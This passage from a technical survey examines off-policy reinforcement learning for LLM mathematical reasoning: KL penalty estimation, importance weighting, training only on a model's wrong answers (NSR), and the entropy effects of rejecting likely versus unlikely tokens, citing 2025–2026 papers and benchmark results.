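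*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) separately compares asymmetric REINFORCE with GRPO in off-policy training. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% and GRPO 46.4%. With its lower baseline, asymmetric REINFORCE did better on MATH (79.2% against 70.2%) and GSM8K (85.8% against 80.4%), but worse on the three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 14.2% against GRPO's 18.5%.

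### Estimating a reverse KL penalty from old samples

A baseline can supply a forward KL penalty with little extra computation because the dataset already contains the sampling policy's outputs, but estimating reverse KL from old samples requires importance weights. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the KL term in the original GRPO objective omits these weights. Its gradient therefore differs from that of the intended penalty, and the difference grows as the samples get older.

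The corrected method also limits extreme importance weights and refreshes the reference from time to time. On the 2025 AIME, its reverse KL version reached 52.1% at its best, compared with 50.3% for the forward KL version, 47.4% for DAPO (a variant of GRPO) and 40.6% for GRPO. On the 2024 AIME, forward KL was ahead by about two points. The differences between the two KL versions are small, so the direction of the penalty seems to have mattered less here than in PMPO, where the rejection term has no bound. The method differs from GRPO in several ways, so the comparison between them doesn't isolate the effect of the missing weights.

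Two papers from October 2026 examine what a KL penalty contributes when samples are old. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove that an update based on old samples leaves the best policy unchanged, once training has reached it, in only two cases. In the first, the samples have importance weights for whole answers, which makes the update noisy. In the second, the reward includes a reverse KL penalty and the baseline has one particular value.

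In the Australian example, with a reward of −1 for "Sydney", 0 for the other cities and β = 1, the best policy under the KL penalty answers "Sydney" 43% of the time. At that policy, subtracting the penalty β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] from each answer's reward gives −0.55 for all three cities. With a baseline of −0.55, every sample therefore has a weight of zero, whichever policy generated it. If training lowers the probability of "Sydney" any further, the weight on old "Sydney" samples becomes positive, and training on them raises the probability again.

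The average of the penalised rewards in a group can serve as the baseline. Cao and colleagues show that the method is equivalent to minimising a squared error, which gives it a finite target, as in IPO. Old rejected samples therefore stop changing the model once it reaches that target, even without importance weights. Any β above zero provides such a target, so there is no threshold like PMPO's, although a small β puts the target very far away.

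This training is guaranteed to find a good policy only if the old samples cover everything the model might learn to do. Cao and colleagues prove that if the baseline is lowered by a constant, the samples need to cover only the policy the model is compared with. They interpret the lower baseline as pessimism about outputs that are rare in the data. Their work is theoretical, and a real training run may not reach the best policy even though that policy is a fixed point.

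### Importance weights and a KL penalty together

Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) test a method called Proximal KL in *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*. It gives each token its own importance weight, which avoids multiplying hundreds of ratios together. It also subtracts a reverse KL penalty from the reward, and this penalty covers the current token and the ones after it. The reference is a recent copy of the policy, as in most of the PMPO experiments.

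In one set of experiments, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and refreshed the sampling policy only once every 64 updates. Two methods with token-level importance weights but no KL penalty collapsed at 8B and 32B, and one of them, CISPO, also collapsed at 1.7B. Proximal KL stayed stable at all four sizes with the same β of 0.30. GRPO, which ignores samples whose ratios have moved too far, was also stable but learned more slowly. At 8B it took about 640 updates to reach 50% accuracy on the training problems, while Proximal KL took about 200.

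These collapses don't contradict the TOPR results, because token-level weights shrink much more slowly than TOPR's weight on the whole solution. If every token of a 300-token rejected solution becomes 1% less likely, TOPR's weight falls to about 5%, while each token-level weight is still 99%. Token-level weights therefore do little to limit how strongly training lowers the probability of a rejected answer.

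The KL penalty was not enough by itself either. When Bai and colleagues kept β at 0.30 but removed the importance weights, accuracy on held-out problems fell substantially. It also fell when they replaced the token weights with a single average for the whole answer.

A second set of experiments controlled the delay between sampling and training. Proximal KL beat GRPO in all seven off-policy comparisons, by at most 2.58 percentage points averaged over eight benchmarks. With fresh samples, the two methods were about equal. For the 4B model, Proximal KL led by 1.0 point when samples were up to 4 policy versions old and by 2.2 points when they were up to 16 versions old. Bai and colleagues adjusted their own method's settings by hand after inspecting early learning curves, which may explain part of its lead.

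They used β values from 0.03, for runs with no delay in sampling, to 0.60, for a run with old samples and a high learning rate, but did not sweep β systematically. The strength of the penalty also depends on how many later tokens it counts. Each token can add at most 0.05 · β to the penalty, so at β = 0.30 the total can reach about 1 over 64 tokens and 15 over 1,000.

The closest thing to a sweep is a comparison of these windows on the 1.7B model. Intermediate windows did better on the 2024 AIME than counting all remaining tokens, both at the default β of 0.30 and at 0.075 with a 64-token window. The model improved more slowly when only the current token was counted and β was raised to 4.80, which gives the same maximum total penalty as the 64-token run.

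## Training only on a model's fresh wrong answers

Fresh samples avoid the main danger of saved batches, because an error rarely appears in them once the model has nearly stopped making it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two models only on the models' own fresh wrong answers to mathematics problems, a method they call negative sample reinforcement (NSR). They used no KL penalty, and the results came close to those of standard reinforcement learning.

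### Two models trained on their own mistakes

The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B. Each batch contained 1,024 of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight attempts at each. A program checked the final answers. NSR gave every wrong attempt a reward of −1 and ignored the correct ones. Positive sample reinforcement (PSR) gave correct attempts a reward of +1 and ignored the wrong ones. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶. PPO and GRPO, which learn from both kinds of attempt, were the comparisons.

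Zhu and colleagues measured the results with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate Pass@k, they sampled n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones and computed

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k attempts contains only wrong ones.

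Pass@k favours variety when k is large. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% at every k. A model that solves each problem half the time also has a Pass@1 of 50%, but its Pass@8 is above 99%.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH and on two sets of competition problems. The last row shows a variant of NSR that also trains on correct attempts, with a reward of only 0.1.

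| Method | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 | AMC23, Pass@1 | AMC23, Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PSR | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| NSR | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
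| NSR with correct attempts at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, NSR raised Pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO. NSR lost nothing at Pass@256, where PSR lost almost six points. The competition results point the same way but are much less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and NSR's lead over GRPO at Pass@256 is one problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, which could inflate the score of a model that spreads its answers widely.

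Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off. NSR raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, almost the same as GRPO's 93.9 and close to the 94.5 that the original model scored with reasoning switched on. PSR did not improve the score. Because the model already had the ability, this result is evidence that rejecting wrong answers can bring out existing skills, but it offers little evidence on whether doing so can teach new ones.

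### Why the push limits itself

Zhu and colleagues use the logits to show how the push on fresh samples fades. Training lowers the logit of a rejected token with probability p in proportion to p · (1 − p). It raises the logit of every other token in proportion to p times that token's own probability, so both changes approach zero as p does.

These formulas describe the average over many samples. In a single update, the training loss divides by the probability the token had when the model wrote it, which cancels the factor p. A rare wrong token therefore still gets a nearly full push the few times it appears.

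NSR's objective also has a lower bound, unlike the log-probability that gradient ascent minimises. With fresh samples, NSR minimises the total probability of wrong answers, which can't fall below zero. But for a single rejected output, fresh sampling changes only the speed of training. In the three-output example with C rejected, the average update needs about 5,500 steps to reduce C's probability to 0.0001, compared with five for gradient ascent on a fixed dataset. By then, A has about 95% of the probability, as it does with NPO.

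Two settings restrained the training somewhat. Clipping stopped penalizing a rejected token once its probability had fallen by more than 20% since the model wrote the batch. An entropy bonus, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁴, slightly rewarded the model for spreading its probability more evenly. PPO, GRPO and PSR used the same two settings, so neither explains NSR's advantage at large k.

The limit applies to each error separately. When a model can't solve a problem, it replaces one wrong answer with another, and training keeps lowering the probability of its wrong answers for as long as the problem stays unsolved.

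### The same average update as training on correct answers

The probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to 1, so lowering the total for wrong answers raises the total for right ones by the same amount. On perfectly fresh samples, NSR and PSR therefore have the same average gradient, apart from details such as how the loss averages over tokens. They differ by a constant baseline, which matters only on old samples. There, the two methods correspond to the baselines of 0 and −1 in the previous section's table.

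The large gap between NSR and PSR must then come from chance in sampling and from training on answers that aren't perfectly fresh, as happens with several updates per batch. Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions and the model is equally likely to write either. PSR raises the probability of whichever one happens to appear more often. The model then writes the other less often, and a solution that becomes rare enough may never appear in a sample again. NSR makes no direct update on either solution, so chance mostly affects which wrong answers become rare first. This would explain why PSR loses variety and NSR keeps it.

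The amount of noise depends on how often the model is right. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, NSR learns from the 10% of attempts that fail, which are informative. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, NSR learns from the 99% that fail. The updates from those failures almost cancel on average, as the updates from a constant baseline do, so PSR has the clearer signal on such a problem.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in *Mirage or Method?*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SynLogic, a set of artificial logic puzzles that both models could solve only very rarely before training. They trained for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and then with only each model's wrong attempts or only its correct ones.

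| Model and test | Before training | Both kinds | Wrong attempts only | Correct attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone (NSR) works only where the model is already strong, which is slightly too pessimistic. They class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet it gained 4.4 points from training on wrong answers alone, compared with 6.1 from training on both right and wrong answers. NSR may work as long as the model occasionally succeeds. On SynLogic, where the models almost never succeeded, it failed completely.

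### Rejecting the likeliest output

Zhu and colleagues found that the entropy of the model's predictions changed little under NSR and dropped quickly under PSR. The three-output example shows how entropy can stay near its original level under NSR despite the squeezing effect, in which rejection concentrates probability on the most likely output. The table shows the result of one gradient ascent step of size 1 against each output in turn. Entropy is −Σ p · log p, which has a maximum of 1.10 for three outputs.

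| Rejected output | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| A | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.84 |

Rejecting A, the most likely output, makes the distribution flatter, while rejecting B or C makes it more concentrated. If the rejected output's probability is above the sum of the squared probabilities, a small step raises the probability of every other output. This applies to A, because its probability is 0.5 and the sum is 0.38. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the change in entropy after a small step, which predicts that entropy rises after rejecting A and falls after rejecting B or C.

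Many of the rejected answers in Ren and Sutherland's experiments were improbable under the model. With fresh samples, most updates come from probable wrong answers, because the model produces those most often.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both right and wrong answers and changing the penalty on a fifth of the tokens in the wrong ones. Entropy rose when they strengthened the penalty on the most likely tokens and fell when they strengthened it on the least likely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that entropy stayed high when training left out every token with a positive score, and collapsed most severely when it left out every token with a negative score.

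*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) still blames squeezing for the loss of variety in reinforcement learning. It argues that negative feedback speeds up an irreversible collapse because each alternative gains in proportion to its current probability. The alternatives do gain in that proportion, but whether the distribution becomes flatter or more concentrated depends on the probability of the rejected token, which the argument leaves out.

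*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about GRPO. Its proof includes only the fall in the rejected output's logit and concludes that nearly all other outputs lose probability. This is a sign error, because lowering one logit alone raises the probability of every other output by the same proportion. Squeezing happens only because the other logits rise by unequal amounts.

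Their experiments are more useful than the proof, though they don't isolate the effect of rejecting wrong answers, because GRPO also rewards correct ones. Training on 3,000 problems with GRPO lowered the average Pass@128 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five competition benchmarks from 40.0 to 36.7, but raised that of the 7B model from 34.7 to 48.0. The 7B model's gain suggests that rejecting wrong answers doesn't always concentrate probability enough to lower Pass@128. Zhu and colleagues' PSR results suggest that rewarding correct answers could have caused the 1.5B model's loss.

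Huo and colleagues' remedy alternates GRPO with short phases in which the model imitates its own recent answers, especially unlikely ones. It raised the two averages to 42.0 and 50.0. With 5,000 problems, however, the 7B model scored 48.7 with the remedy and 50.7 with GRPO alone. The imitation phases lasted only four steps at a thousandth of the usual learning rate, so some of these differences may be noise.

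### Collapse in the other direction

Flattening can also go too far. Suppose the next token has a probability of 0.9, a sensible alternative has 0.09, and thousands of meaningless tokens share the remaining 0.01. If training rejects the likely token, the log-probability of the alternative rises by about 0.17 times the step size, and that of each meaningless token rises by about 0.08 times the step size. Many such updates can make meaningless tokens common.

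Tang and colleagues saw this happen. They trained three models for 300 steps without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, using wrong attempts only, correct attempts only, or both:

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with wrong attempts alone, but less than with both. Its Pass@32 only matched DAPO's.
- Qwen3-8B-Base made no steady progress with wrong attempts alone and eventually produced garbled text. With correct attempts alone, it learned to guess answers without reasoning.
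- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model, got worse with either kind alone.

Training on wrong attempts alone thus clearly succeeded only on one of the models that Zhu and colleagues had used. The replication was also a harder test because it split each batch into 16 smaller ones for separate updates, compared with four in the original, so more of the training used slightly old answers. Tang and colleagues also found that training on wrong answers widened the gap between the probabilities computed by the software that writes the answers and those computed by the software that trains the model. This gap makes even new answers slightly off-policy.

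YSS and colleagues also link rising entropy to collapse in DAPO runs that learned from both correct and incorrect answers. They chose settings under which Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B collapsed, and in every case entropy rose sharply as the reward fell. When they removed the token updates that their formula predicted would increase entropy most, training remained stable for all four combinations of model and dataset. When they also removed the updates that reduce entropy, collapse came earlier than in the unfiltered runs, after about 250 steps instead of 500 for Gemma3-4B on MATH-500. Since this second filter removed more of the training signal, the benefit of the first can't come simply from training less.

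*R³L* (2026) describes a related danger when most answers in a batch are wrong. Training then mostly lowers the probability of likely tokens in those answers without strongly raising the probability of any alternative, and the model loses the structure of its earlier answers.

Zhu and colleagues also found that NSR's performance fell noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps, while the variant that gives correct attempts a weight of 0.1 did not have this problem. They suggest using NSR as a warm-up before ordinary training. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, the same variant beat GRPO on all three models, including the two on which training on wrong attempts alone had failed. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it averaged 45.3 and GRPO averaged 42.5. A small amount of training on correct attempts seems to provide most of the stability that NSR lacks. The best amount isn't settled, since Tang and colleagues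 got their best validation results when correct attempts had half the weight of wrong ones, rather than a tenth.

### Whether the KL penalty matters

Zhu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for PPO and GRPO but no KL penalty for NSR and PSR, which they say performed better without it. They argue that the penalty often has a negligible effect in reasoning training, where developers either set it very low or remove it. Tang and colleagues removed the penalty, and Huo and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 for GRPO.

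A coefficient of 0.001 is very small. In PPO, where the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a divergence of 100 nats would lower the reward by only 0.1, while the rewards for right and wrong answers differ by 2. Removing such a small penalty should hardly matter, but we can't infer from this what a substantial one would do. Zhu and colleagues report no sweep of the coefficient for NSR, and they don't say whether a penalty would have prevented the decline in long runs, where it seems most likely to help. The recipes they cite in support of dropping the penalty, such as DAPO, also reward correct answers.

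PMPO collapsed on rejected outputs with a KL coefficient of 1 or less, yet NSR worked with a coefficient of zero. The age of the samples probably explains much of the difference, because if PMPO refreshed its reference after every step, its update for a given prompt would match NSR's up to a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues also used two models that were strong at mathematics, which helped NSR because the probability taken from wrong answers could move to good alternatives. They acknowledge their focus on Qwen models as a limitation.

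### Which wrong answers teach most

NSR treats all wrong answers alike, though some contain far more useful information than others. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, Di, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write convincing solutions that end in the wrong answer. They rewarded it for combining a wrong final answer with correct formatting and high scores from automatic judges of reasoning. In one example, a judge gave such a solution 3.34, compared with 3.21 for the correct solution and −3.13 for an ordinary wrong answer.

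They then paired these solutions with correct ones and used DPO to train three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The convincing errors were the only kind of wrong answer that improved the average score of all three. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average over seven benchmarks rose by about two points.

This advice may not apply to rejection-only training. A convincing wrong solution shares most of its steps with a correct one. In DPO, training on the correct solution raises the probability of those shared steps, which offsets the effect of rejecting them, but nothing in NSR does this directly. NSR protects the shared steps only partly, because rejecting a token with a probability near 1 barely changes that probability.

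Wrong solutions can contain a lot of good material. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base to imitate 19,000 long solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, all with wrong final answers. The trained model scored 41.7% on the 2024 AIME. The same base model scored 52.8% when trained on the same number of correct solutions, and its standard instruction-tuned version scored 10.0%. The wrong solutions often included sound steps, such as noticing a mistake and trying another approach.

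Their own method divides each wrong solution into steps and has two automatic judges check every step. If both mark a step as correct, training penalises it less or even rewards it. This improved results on mathematics and programming tests compared with methods that penalise the whole solution. The method also used a fixed dataset, correct solutions and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so these results don't show how much the same change would help NSR. Making that change to NSR would also require judges that can recognise correct steps, and their verdicts would be a weak form of the positive label that rejection-only training lacks.
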